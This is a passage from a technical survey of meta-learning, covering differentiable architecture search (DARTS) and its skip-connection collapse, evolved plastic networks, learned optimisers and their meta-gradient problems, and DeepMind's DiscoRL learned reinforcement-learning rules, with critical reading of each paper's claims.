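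Apart from the proofs, the only evidence is numerical illustrations for swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones, in which breaking even one of the conditions could make the error grow without limit. The bounds are worst-case and Bychkov calls them conservative, so a swarm that violates them may still behave well. They are also derived for a model, so they may not hold for real drones whose dynamics the model omits.

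## Changing the architecture while the weights train

A step size varies continuously, so its controller can follow a gradient, but an architecture usually consists of discrete choices, like the degree of the polynomial classifier. The obvious way to compare the options is to train a model for each, which came to take a great deal of computation for image classifiers. By 2018, the best automatic searches for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took 2,000 GPU-days of reinforcement learning or 3,150 GPU-days of evolution. *DARTS* (differentiable architecture search; Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut the search to four GPU-days by replacing each discrete choice with a continuous blend of the options and adjusting the blend while the weights train.

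### How DARTS works

DARTS designs a cell, a small building block that the final network repeats many times. A cell takes the outputs of the two previous cells, computes four intermediate results from them, and joins these into its own output. To compute each intermediate result, the cell applies an operation to each of its two inputs and each earlier intermediate result, then adds the outcomes. The eight candidate operations are four kinds of convolution (a filter that slides over the image), two kinds of pooling (which summarises neighbouring values), the skip connection (which copies its input unchanged) and zero (which means no connection). Only the convolutions have weights to train.

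During the search, every connection computes all eight candidates and takes a weighted average:

$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\varphi_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\varphi_{o'}}}.$$

Each $\varphi_o$ is an adjustable score. If three candidates all have a score of 0, each gets a share of one third, and raising one score to 1 raises its share to 0.58. The network uses two types of cell, each with 14 connections and eight scores per connection, so 224 continuous scores replace a choice among about $10^{18}$ discrete architectures.

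The scores are the meta-parameters of a bilevel problem, with half of the training images held out for validation. Solving this exactly would mean training the network to the end before every change of the scores. DARTS instead repeats a short cycle:

1. Compute trial weights one training step ahead, $w' = w - \xi \nabla_w L_{tr}(w, \varphi)$.
2. Move $\varphi$ downhill on $L_{val}(w', \varphi)$, treating $w'$ as a stand-in for the fully trained weights.
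3. Discard $w'$ and take an ordinary training step on $w$ under the new scores.

The meta-gradient in the middle step has two terms:

$$\nabla_\varphi L_{val}(w', \varphi) \;-\; \xi\, \nabla^2_{\varphi, w} L_{tr}(w, \varphi)\, \nabla_{w'} L_{val}(w', \varphi).$$

The first term is the direct effect of the scores, and the second is their effect through the training step. The second term contains a very large matrix of second derivatives. DARTS avoids computing this matrix by nudging the weights in two opposite directions and comparing the resulting gradients. Setting $\xi = 0$ drops the second term and makes the search faster.

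A two-variable problem from the same paper shows the error these shortcuts can introduce. Let $L_{tr} = (w - \varphi)^2$ and $L_{val} = \varphi w - 2\varphi + 1$. The trained weight is $w = \varphi$, so the true outer loss is $(\varphi - 1)^2$, which is minimised at $\varphi = 1$. With $\xi = 0$, the controller follows the slope $w - 2$, and both variables settle at 2. With the one-step approximation, they settle at $\varphi = 2/(1 + 2\xi)$. This gives the correct value of 1 when $\xi = \tfrac12$, because a single step of that size solves the inner problem, but gives 1.67 when $\xi = 0.1$.

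Slowing the controller down doesn't move any of these resting points. The two-timescale theorem concerns where the controller's own direction vanishes, and with a truncated meta-gradient that need not be where the outer loss is smallest. (Liu and colleagues remark that the one-step gradient reduces to the $\xi = 0$ version once the weights reach their inner optimum. Their own example contradicts this: at $w = \varphi$ the two still differ by $2\xi\varphi$.)

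DARTS doesn't have a slow controller. It updates the scores once for every update of the weights. The step size for the weights falls from 0.025 to zero during the search, and the paper describes no matching decline for the scores. The ratio of the scores' step size to the weights' step size therefore grows, whereas the theorem requires it to approach zero. Liu and colleagues say they know of no convergence guarantee for the method.

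When the search ends, DARTS turns the blend into an ordinary network. For each intermediate result, it keeps the two strongest operations other than zero, taken from different inputs, and deletes the rest. DARTS runs the search four times and keeps the cell that does best on validation images after a short training run from scratch. It then discards the search weights, stacks 20 copies of the cell instead of the 8 used in the search, and trains this larger network from scratch.

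The chosen cell reached a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, against 3.00% with $\xi = 0$ and 2.55% for the best evolved network. The best of 24 random cells reached 3.29%, so the hand-designed set of candidates accounted for much of the quality. Keeping the validation data separate also lowered the error. When Liu and colleagues pooled the two halves of the data and optimised scores and weights alternately on all of it, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than random search. Updating scores and weights simultaneously on the pooled data gave 3.56%. Pooling had also hurt accuracy in Franceschi and colleagues' image experiment.

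### The collapse into skip connections

Other groups soon reported that DARTS did no better than random search on their problems. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the failure in four reduced search spaces, S1 to S4, using three image datasets for each. Three of the spaces only removed options from the original, which should have made the search easier. DARTS nevertheless filled almost every connection with a skip connection, leaving a network with very little to train. In the fourth space, each operation could be either a convolution or random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

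In a fifth space, with only 81 possible architectures, the team trained all of them beforehand and so knew the best one. DARTS got close to it and then moved away around epoch 40. The search network's validation error kept converging as the selected architectures got worse, so it did not reveal the decline. The outer controller did minimise its objective, but that objective measured the blend's performance, not that of the network the final step would extract from it.

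These can differ even at a single connection. Suppose its best blend is 60% skip connection and 40% convolution, because the convolution adds a useful correction to the input that the skip connection copies. The final step keeps only the skip connection, so the correction is lost.

Zela and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the curvature of the validation loss. The matrix of second derivatives of $L_{val}$ with respect to the scores, its Hessian, describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{max}$ gives the sharpest bend. If the final step changes the scores by $\delta$, starting from a minimum, the loss rises by roughly

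$$\tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta \;\le\; \tfrac12\, \lambda_{max} \lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

The final step is therefore more likely to reduce accuracy at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. During standard DARTS runs, $\lambda_{max}$ rose along with the test error of the selected architectures. Across 24 architectures from S1 on CIFAR-10, the two had a correlation of 0.867. In the measured cases, making the search network's blend discrete never caused a large drop in accuracy when curvature was low.

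This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it. The final network gets new weights, so damage to a network with the old weights is only indirect evidence about the final network's test error. The 24 architectures also came from runs with different amounts of regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), which could have affected curvature and test error separately.

The remedy was to stop the search early. Every epoch, the procedure averages $\lambda_{max}$ over a five-epoch window and compares the average with the one from five epochs before. If the average eigenvalue has grown by more than a third (an old-to-new ratio below 0.75), the search stops and returns the earlier architecture. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in percent, as means and standard deviations over three runs.

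| Space | Candidates on each connection | DARTS | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | two, preselected per connection | 4.66 ± 0.71 | 3.05 ± 0.07 |
| S2 | convolution, skip | 4.42 ± 0.40 | 3.41 ± 0.14 |
| S3 | convolution, skip, zero | 4.12 ± 0.85 | 3.71 ± 1.14 |
| S4 | convolution, noise | 6.95 ± 0.18 | 4.17 ± 0.21 |

Early stopping cut the error on S1 with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 9.88% to 2.80%. On S3 with CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.41 points, well within the spread of three runs, so Zela and colleagues overstate the result when they say early stopping brought a significant improvement in every setting.

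They also kept $\lambda_{max}$ low by regularising the inner learner more strongly during the search, using a larger penalty on the weights or masking parts of the images. The clearest case was a stereo-vision task, in which the network estimates how far each pixel shifts between two camera views. With no data augmentation, the search network had a validation error of 4.49 and the final network had a test error of 3.83. With the strongest augmentation, the validation error rose to 7.45 but the test error fell to 2.33. Choosing the amount of augmentation by the search network's validation error would therefore have missed the best setting.

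One variant automates the adjustment by returning to the earlier architecture whenever the curvature alarm goes off, then continuing with more regularisation. This adds a third level above the scores, which uses curvature as its evidence and has a fixed acceptance rule.

### Which repairs lasted

Zela and colleagues compared their repairs with random search that shares one set of weights among all candidates. Taking the best of four runs for each method, random search beat plain DARTS on nine of the twelve combinations of space and dataset, all except those with the noise operation. DARTS with a stronger weight penalty beat random search on eight of the twelve. In the original, full search space, the stronger penalty made no difference on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues had tuned DARTS, but it lowered the error on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, from 20.58% to 18.01%. It did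 worse than plain DARTS only once, on S1 with SVHN, where its error of 4.79% was slightly higher.

*μDARTS* (2021) and *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) confirmed that the eigenvalue grows in standard DARTS. Using this warning sign as a stopping rule is more contentious. Chu, Wang and colleagues (a different Chu from the one behind the hypergradient analysis) object in *DARTS-* (2020) that a badly chosen threshold rejects good architectures, especially since the search is noisy. They attribute the collapse to a built-in advantage of skip connections, which can recover from a low share and become dominant. To fix this, they add an auxiliary skip connection beside the candidates, so that the candidate skip connection no longer gets credit for a benefit the network already has.

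Several other repairs also target skip connections. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey, describes one method that randomly disables them early in the search and another that stops as soon as a normal cell contains two. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found that test error rose with the proportion of skip connections, and tried removing them from the search and putting them back afterwards. These methods would not help in the space with the noise operation, which has no skip connections to limit. Regularising the inner learner did help there, cutting the CIFAR-10 error from 7.20% to 3.56%, and it also worked outside image classification. Regularisation therefore has the broadest support of these repairs, although most of it comes from the team that proposed the method.

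*DARTS without a Validation Set* instead uses an outer objective that needs no held-out images. On the space with only convolutions and skip connections, a deeper version of standard DARTS selected up to 16 skip connections out of 16. The new objective produced a moderate number, and none in a shallow search network. So held-out data did not prevent the collapse in standard DARTS, and a suitable objective could avoid it without held-out data.

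*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents differentiable search as DARTS did, with blended operations, alternating updates and a final choice of the strongest operation. The formulation has lasted despite its early failures, though one paper can't show how often engineers now design networks this way.

### Evolving the structure, adapting the weights by reward

DARTS keeps a single network and changes its structure at almost every step. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, keep a population of networks and hold each structure fixed while its weights adapt. They build on NEAT, an evolutionary method from 2002 that mutates both the connections of a network and their strengths. Their version, NEOL, leaves the strengths to an inner learner. One generation works as follows:

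1. Build a network from each structure in the population and let it control a simulated task for up to 1,000 time steps.
2. After every time step, update each weight from the activity of the two units it connects and the reward just received.
3. Use the total reward as the structure's fitness.
4. Breed the next generation from the fittest structures, sometimes adding a unit or a connection.

The simplest of the three plasticity rules tested is a Hebbian rule gated by reward, $\Delta w = \eta \beta\, r\, x\, y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the units on either side of the connection, $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ scales the reward. Weights can grow without limit under this rule, so Oja's rule adds a decay term, $\Delta w = \eta\beta\, r\, y\,(x - y w)$. The BCM rule, $\Delta w = \eta\beta\, r\, y\,(y - \theta)\,x$, strengthens a connection only when the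 receiving unit's activity exceeds a sliding threshold $\theta$. None of the three rules requires gradients to be passed back through the network.

The theory covers a simplified version with a fixed pool of $M$ structures and losses between 0 and 1. The regret $R_T$ over $T$ rounds has the best single structure with the best fixed weights as its benchmark. Lin and Chen prove

$$\mathbb E[R_T] \;\le\; C D U \sqrt T + \sqrt{\tfrac12\, T \log M},$$

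so the average regret per round goes to zero. The bound rests on these assumptions:

- The weights stay in a bounded convex region of diameter $D$, and the direction of each update, $u_t$, has length at most $U$.
- The selector multiplies the probability of each structure by $e^{-\gamma \cdot \text{loss}}$ after every round and rescales, so structures with low losses gain probability gradually.
- The selector sees the loss of every structure in the pool in every round.
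- For the current weights $w_t$ and any alternative $v$, the loss at $w_t$ exceeds the loss at $v$ by at most $C\,\langle u_t, v - w_t\rangle$. In words, if other weights would do better, the plasticity rule must already point towards them.

The proof splits the regret into two parts. One comes from the selector choosing worse structures than the best one, and the other comes from the best structure's weights lagging behind their ideal values. Standard results from online learning bound each part, and adding the two bounds gives a bound on the total regret.

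In this argument, the weights and the selection probabilities advance together, once per round, at rates that both shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. The ratio of the rates stays constant, so the argument doesn't need the two timescales in the paper's title. The weights don't have to settle before selection because the selector's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, including losses that change as the weights learn. This guarantee requires evaluating the whole pool every round. The experiments do separate the timescales, giving each structure up to 1,000 weight updates before selection.

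The last of Lin and Chen's conditions is very strong, although they call their conditions mild. Every plasticity rule multiplies its update by the reward, so $u_t = 0$ in any round where a network earns no reward. The condition then implies that no other weights would have done better in that round, so it fails when a network is doing badly and could improve.

The bound is also loose for realistic sizes. With 100 weights between −1 and 1 and each component of the update at most 1, $D = 20$ and $U = 10$. For 500 rounds and a pool of 300, the selection term is about 38, but the weight term is at least 4,470, even though the total loss can't exceed 500.

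The experiments used four simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds each. All methods reached the maximum score of 500 at balancing a pole. The other three tasks gave these final scores (mean and standard deviation):

| Task | NEAT | Hebb | Oja | BCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 312 ± 8 | 323 ± 4 | 324 ± 4 | 324 ± 4 |
| Hopping robot | 2,680 ± 604 | 2,820 ± 577 | 2,901 ± 562 | 2,984 ± 480 |
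| Two-legged walker | 150 ± 79 | 233 ± 62 | 227 ± 82 | 217 ± 83 |

The differences from NEAT were statistically significant on all three tasks. However, Lin and Chen chose each method's best settings on the same seeds they used for testing, and they chose from 16 settings for the plastic versions and four for NEAT. The lunar-lander result, with p-values below $10^{-7}$, would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the Hebbian rule's result on the hopping robot, at p = 0.028, might not. Given 10 million time steps, the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and SAC did better on the hopping robot and the walker, and worse on the other two tasks.

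Lin and Chen also compared offspring that inherited the adapted weights with offspring that started again from the weights in the genome, and found little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from adapting within an episode, and very little from accumulating learned weights over generations.

### Do structural changes die out by themselves?

A cap on the number of structural changes would guarantee that the weights eventually get time to settle. In *Teleodynamic Learning*, ter Horst and Zambrano (2026) want the changes to stop without one. Their system, the Distinction Engine, classifies data with logical rules such as "on this side of one plane and not on that side of another". The inner learner adjusts the planes after each example. The outer controller may add a rule, split a rule that gave a wrong answer, or do nothing, and it picks the action with the lowest value of

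$$J = L_{\text{after}} + 0.001\,\Delta C + 0.001\,c.$$

$L_{\text{after}}$ is the loss on the current example after the action, $\Delta C$ is the number of logical elements added, and $c$ is the "energy" the action uses, 5 for a new rule and 8 for a split. The system starts with 10,000 units of energy, gains 10 for each correct prediction and loses 10 for each wrong one. As the rules improve, adding structure should stop being worth the energy it uses.

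The paper states as a proposition that the fraction of steps with a structural change goes to zero with probability 1, but does not prove it, though its appendix proves several other results. The proposition is trivially true of the system as run, because the program forbids optional structural changes after 500 steps or 20 changes, whichever comes first. The paper acknowledges that these caps guarantee the freeze "by construction" and lists stabilisation without them as an open question. Even a proof of the proposition would not establish a freeze, because a system that changes its structure at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops changing, even though the fraction of steps with a change goes to zero.

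At these settings, the costs seem unlikely to limit changes without the caps. In units of loss, the cost is 0.006 for adding a simple rule and roughly 0.015 for splitting one. Raising the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the loss by 0.02, more than either cost. The energy limit does not restrict changes either, since the system would still have 4,840 units after 500 wrong predictions and 20 splits. The paper also cites cooldown periods as a reason why changes become rare, but its published algorithm and parameter list contain none.

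Ter Horst and Zambrano report a median freeze at step 450, before the 500-step limit, as evidence that the system stops by itself. But the algorithm sets its freeze flag only when it reaches one of the caps, so an early freeze suggests that it reached the cap of 20 changes. The number of rules is consistent with this. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, the system must create one rule per species, and 20 further changes add one rule each, for a total of 23. The learning curves level off at 22 to 24 rules, although a table elsewhere in the paper lists 7.

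The most informative comparison is a run without the structural freeze, which produced more than 40 rules and 86.7% accuracy on Iris, against 93.3% with the caps. According to the setup section, all costs were active in this run, which would mean that the costs alone failed to contain the growth. According to a later section, the run had no coupling between structure and energy, in which case it doesn't test whether the costs alone can contain the growth.

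Ter Horst and Zambrano give a convergence proof for the inner learner, but it holds only while the set of rules stays fixed. It can therefore apply once structural changes have stopped, and in the reported system a cap set by the designer determines when that happens. The proof's last step also assumes a convex loss, although they state in the abstract that the guarantee does not depend on convexity.

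## Learned update rules: learned optimisers and DiscoRL

In the systems described so far, people wrote the formula that turns gradients or rewards into new weights, and the outer controller tuned the formula's constants or changed the network around it. A learned update rule replaces the formula with a neural network whose weights are the meta-parameters $\varphi$. The outer controller can therefore change how the inner learner uses each piece of information, as well as how large each weight update is.

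Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, built a small rule of this kind. It is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 weights, and it runs separately on every weight $w$ of the model in training. Its inputs are the gradient for $w$, the value of $w$, running averages of past gradients over several timescales, and a code for the iteration number. It outputs a direction $d$ and the logarithm $a$ of a step size, which give the update

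$$w' = w - e^{a} d.$$

Gradient descent is the special case in which $d$ is the gradient and $a$ never changes. The rule uses the same 1,000 numbers for every weight, so it can train a model of any size.

To train the rule, the outer controller starts a fresh model, applies the rule $T$ times, averages the model's loss over the run, and adjusts $\varphi$ to lower that average. Metz and colleagues ran 10,000 inner steps on small image classifiers with 20,000 weights each. On tasks of that type, the trained rule reached a lower test loss, and in less time, than tuned versions of Adam, RMSProp and gradient descent with momentum.

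Andrychowicz and colleagues made the approach popular in 2016 with a recurrent network that updated each weight separately. It beat hand-designed optimisers on tasks like those it was trained on, but did badly when the model being optimised used a different activation function. To address this, Google trained VeLO (2022) on a wide range of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine learning chip). VeLO needed no tuning on many new tasks, but it still performed poorly on models much larger than those in its training and on much longer runs, which had been a problem for learned optimisers from the start.

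### Exploding and chaotic meta-gradients

A single weight with the loss $w^2/2$ already shows one difficulty. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ gives $w_T = (1-\alpha)^T w_0$, so the derivative of the final loss with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$-T\, w_0^2\, (1-\alpha)^{2T-1}.$$

For $w_0 = 1$ and $T = 100$, this is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ at $\alpha = 1.9$ and about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ at $\alpha = 2.1$. With many weights, the factor $1-\alpha$ becomes the matrix $I - \alpha H$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss at that step. The meta-gradient contains the product of these matrices over the whole run, which can grow exponentially if they stretch vectors in some direction.

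Clipping can limit the size of such a gradient, but the gradient may also carry little useful information. Metz and colleagues illustrated this with the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a shallow minimum at $w = 0$ and a deeper one near 3.6. They started at $w = -1.2$ and varied the momentum. With low momentum the weight stops in the first minimum, with more it passes through to the second, and with more still it swings between them before settling in one or the other. The final loss therefore changes almost discontinuously at certain values of the momentum, and there are more of these values as the run gets longer. The gradient is enormous at these values and close to zero a short distance away.

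The team saw similar behaviour in a two-layer network trained with Adam. They varied the step size only between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and kept all randomness fixed. The runs began together but separated within 40 steps into very different trained models.

### Short runs favour quick gains

Shorter runs avoid the explosion and cost less, but they change what the outer controller optimises. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed the effect on quadratic losses with noisy gradients. Two weights are enough to reproduce it. Let the loss be

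$$L = \tfrac12\,(w_1^2 + 0.01\, w_2^2),$$

with noise of variance 1 in the gradient for $w_1$ and none in the gradient for $w_2$. The start is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 10$, so each weight contributes half of an initial loss of 1. One step with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$\mathbb E[w_1'^2] = (1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbb E[w_1^2] + \alpha^2, \qquad w_2' = (1 - 0.01\alpha)\,w_2.$$

A greedy controller chooses the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected loss after the next step. Setting the derivative to zero gives

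$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb E[w_1^2] + 10^{-4} w_2^2}{\mathbb E[w_1^2] + 1 + 10^{-6} w_2^2}.$$

This starts at 0.505 and falls to about 0.02 within 100 steps. A patient schedule instead keeps $\alpha = 1$ for 200 steps and then uses 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/101. The expected losses are:

| Step | Greedy | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.42 | 0.013 |

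The greedy schedule still has the lower loss at step 200, but at step 300 its loss is about thirty times the other schedule's. Cutting the step size immediately removes noise from $w_1$, which looks like progress, but $w_2$ needs hundreds of large steps to reach its minimum, and the greedy controller never takes them. Slowing the outer controller would not help, just as it would not help with the truncated meta-gradient in DARTS.

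Wu and colleagues proved that greedy choices are optimal for gradient descent when all directions share the same curvature and noise, and noted that this also holds for quadratics without noise. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present when training a neural network. In their experiments on standard datasets, controllers with a 100-step horizon set step sizes several orders of magnitude too small. Some controllers that adapted the step size during training made the inner learner progress very slowly.

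A common compromise is to split a long run into windows and differentiate only within each window. This saves memory and computation, but the gradient ignores how a change affects the inner learner in later windows. Metz and colleagues tested this by learning Adam's step size for a small digit classifier over 10,000 inner steps. They started it at 0.001, already near the best value. With very short windows, the controller lowered it away from that value, and the sum of the short-window gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient. Windows of 1,000 steps or more did much better. However, *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) finds no reason to expect the bias to fall steadily as the window grows, so somewhat longer windows may not always help.

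### Estimating long-run effects from short windows

Metz and colleagues smoothed the outer objective. They replaced the loss at $\varphi$ by its average over random perturbations of $\varphi$, which blurs the near-jumps. One estimate of the smoothed gradient differentiates through each perturbed run. The other, called evolution strategies, uses only the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{mean}\big(\varepsilon\, L(\varphi + \varepsilon)\big),$$

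where each $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If perturbations in some direction raise the loss, the average points that way. The team weighted each estimate by the inverse of its measured variance. This mattered because the variance of the differentiated estimate started about five orders of magnitude below the other's and ended about twenty above it.

Short windows still bias the gradient estimate after smoothing. If we apply evolution strategies one window at a time, we credit the loss in a window only to the noise added in that window, although the inner weights at its start already depend on earlier noise. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) corrects this by keeping track of the earlier noise. Many copies of the inner learner run in parallel, and each continues from one window to the next and keeps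 the sum of all the noise it has received, $\xi_n = \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$. The estimate for window $n$ uses $\xi_n$ in place of $\varepsilon_n$, so it includes the effects of noise from all earlier windows. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed objective after every short window, without differentiating through the run.

The drawback is higher variance. Suppose there is one meta-parameter and the loss in window $n$ depends only on the latest noise, as $L = a\varepsilon_n$. The correct gradient is $a$, but the older terms in $\xi_n$ add noise, so a single estimate has variance $a^2(n+1)$. By window 100, the estimate needs about fifty times as many copies to be as accurate as it was in the first window. The problem is milder when earlier noise has lasting effects, because the older terms then carry information. More meta-parameters also require more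 copies, since each copy tests only one random direction at a time.

The proof of unbiasedness also assumes that $\varphi$ stays constant apart from the noise. If the controller updates $\varphi$ after every window, the current inner weights partly reflect older values of $\varphi$. The estimate is then accurate only if $\varphi$ changes slowly compared with the length of an inner run, so this method too needs some timescale separation.

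### What DiscoRL learns

The rules above start from the gradient of a loss chosen in advance. In reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is much of the problem. An agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and must work out which of its actions led to them. Hand-written algorithms usually have the agent predict a value, the total future reward it can expect, and use that prediction to judge its actions. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) asked whether an automated search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value. Their method learned a rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule transferred to Atari games.

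DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, did this on a much larger scale. The inner learner is an agent with weights $w$. Its network outputs a policy $\pi$ (the probabilities of its possible actions) and two vectors of predictions, $y$ and $z$. The vector $y$ depends on the current observation, and $z$ also depends on a candidate action. Nobody specifies what $y$ and $z$ should predict. The agent also makes two predictions with fixed meanings, the value of each action and the policy it will have at the next step.

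The learning rule is a second network, the meta-network, with weights $\varphi$. Discovery works as follows:

1. Agents act in their environments and record what happens.
2. For each stretch of experience, the meta-network takes the agent's policy and predictions, the rewards and the signals that an episode has ended. It processes them backwards in time, so that later events can affect the targets for earlier moments.
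3. The meta-network outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent takes a gradient step that moves its own outputs towards them.
4. After several such steps, new experience shows how much reward the agent now earns, and the outer controller adjusts $\varphi$ to increase it.

The agent's loss in the third step is

$$D(\hat\pi, \pi_w) + D(\hat y, y_w) + D(\hat z, z_w) + L_{aux}(w),$$

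where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $L_{aux}$ trains the two predictions with fixed meanings. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are arbitrary. It can come to use $y$ and $z$ as it likes, for example by making a target at one moment depend on the agent's prediction at the next. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions carried information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be.

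The fourth step uses the same kind of meta-gradient as the bilevel problem, with the agent's expected reward in place of the validation loss. Many agents share one meta-network, each in its own environment, and the controller combines their meta-gradients. Unlike the agents in population-based training, these agents do not compete or copy one another.

To save computation, the meta-gradient goes back through only the last 20 agent updates. Similarly short windows biased the step-size controllers. Two design choices reduce the bias here. The agent's step size is set by hand, so the quantity with the best-documented bias is not among the meta-parameters. The population contains agents at different ages, so the rule must also improve agents late in training. Neither choice removes the bias, and a rule whose benefits take thousands of updates to appear would probably score poorly here too.

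### What people still designed

The meta-network replaces the equations for the targets, but researchers chose the architecture of both networks, the form of the loss and the two predictions with fixed meanings. They also chose the optimiser that applies the gradients, the way agents store and reuse old experience, the games, and reward as the evaluation criterion. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives the agents' lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, after which a new agent takes over. The inner learner therefore restarts regularly, while the update rule carries over from one agent to the next.

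Once discovery ends, $\varphi$ stays fixed and new agents learn from scratch under the finished rule. Freezing $\varphi$ prevents runaway feedback in which a step-size controller and its learner destabilise each other, but it also prevents the controller from repairing the rule when a new task exposes a flaw.

### Scores, transfer and compute

The first version, Disco57, was learned from the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents using it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on these games, above earlier hand-designed rules. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester's score is 1, so 13.86 is nearly fourteen times the human margin over random play.

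New agents earned that score on the same games used to discover the rule, so it doesn't measure transfer. To test transfer, Oh and colleagues ran Disco57 unchanged on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training games, for a total of 103, and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules on three environments that were in neither training set: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They report that results across their benchmarks were better than or competitive with those of the best existing methods, and that using more numerous and varied training games produced better rules.

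Such transfer is possible partly because the meta-network receives only the agent's outputs and the results of its actions, not images. The same rule can therefore train agents with different observations, numbers of actions or network sizes. Oh and colleagues report that it also works for agents that have many more weights and train on much more data than those used to discover it.

According to Gaspard, the search for Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best version after roughly 600 million steps per game, about 34 billion in total. Each game's share equals only three of the longest lifetimes, which is not much for finding an algorithm, though few academic groups could afford the compute.

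### How far the rules travel

Gaspard's own experiment tested whether humans need to design the training games. GREMLIN follows DiscoRL's procedure with sixteen games made from random neural networks. One random network determines how a 32-number state changes after each of four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a second random network, and half depends on a third network's score for the next state. Gaspard kept only games on which a standard algorithm learned to beat constant and repeating actions. Discovery took 225 million steps, including 43 million that supplied separate experience for judging the agents. Disco57's discovery took about 150 times as many steps.

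The comparison used fresh agents, with DQN as the hand-written baseline. DQN learns the value of each action from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer. On six tasks designed by people, the mean returns after 4 million steps, over five agents each, were:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
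| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat its untrained starting point on all six tasks, so experience in random games improved the rule. It lost to DQN on all six. On four new games from the same random family, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Transfer was much better within the family than outside it. With only one discovery run, it is hard to know whether the games or the small budget caused this difference.

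The Disco103 column is more surprising, because a rule with record-level benchmark results scored below DQN on four of the six tasks and was clearly ahead only on Qbert. But the test was hard for Disco103 because Gaspard's agents had small networks, received 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images, and stopped after 4 million steps, a fifth of the shortest lifetime used in DiscoRL's discovery. Its Qbert score was still rising between 500,000 and 4 million steps. Oh and colleagues had tested transfer to larger agents with more data, and these results suggest that transfer to smaller agents with less data is weaker.

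*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines the internals of Disco103. Besides its frozen weights $\varphi$, the rule has a recurrent state, a memory that changes after every agent update, so its computation adapts during an agent's lifetime. In Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant. With its memory intact, the rule reached at least 80% of the normalised maximum score for constants from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule reached that level only for constants from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards.

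Memory from the wrong setting can lower a learner's score. Luo gave new learners with tiny rewards a memory formed under huge rewards. Their mean score was 0.53 when the memory could then change normally, but 0.02 when Luo restored the transferred memory after every update. With memory from a matching setting, learners scored about 0.9 in both cases. These are small games, and in Breakout the rule handled all five reward scales equally well with or without its memory.

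Luo also reversed the effect of the actions in Catch midway through training. Disco103 scored 0.516 higher than DQN on a measure of the learning curve after the switch, but DQN had a larger replay buffer, full of experience from before the reversal. With buffers of equal size, DQN scored 0.090 higher, and when Luo emptied the buffer at the switch, DQN scored 0.315 higher. The learned rule's apparent advantage came from how long the buffers kept old data, which the designers had set by hand.

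### Learning beside another learner

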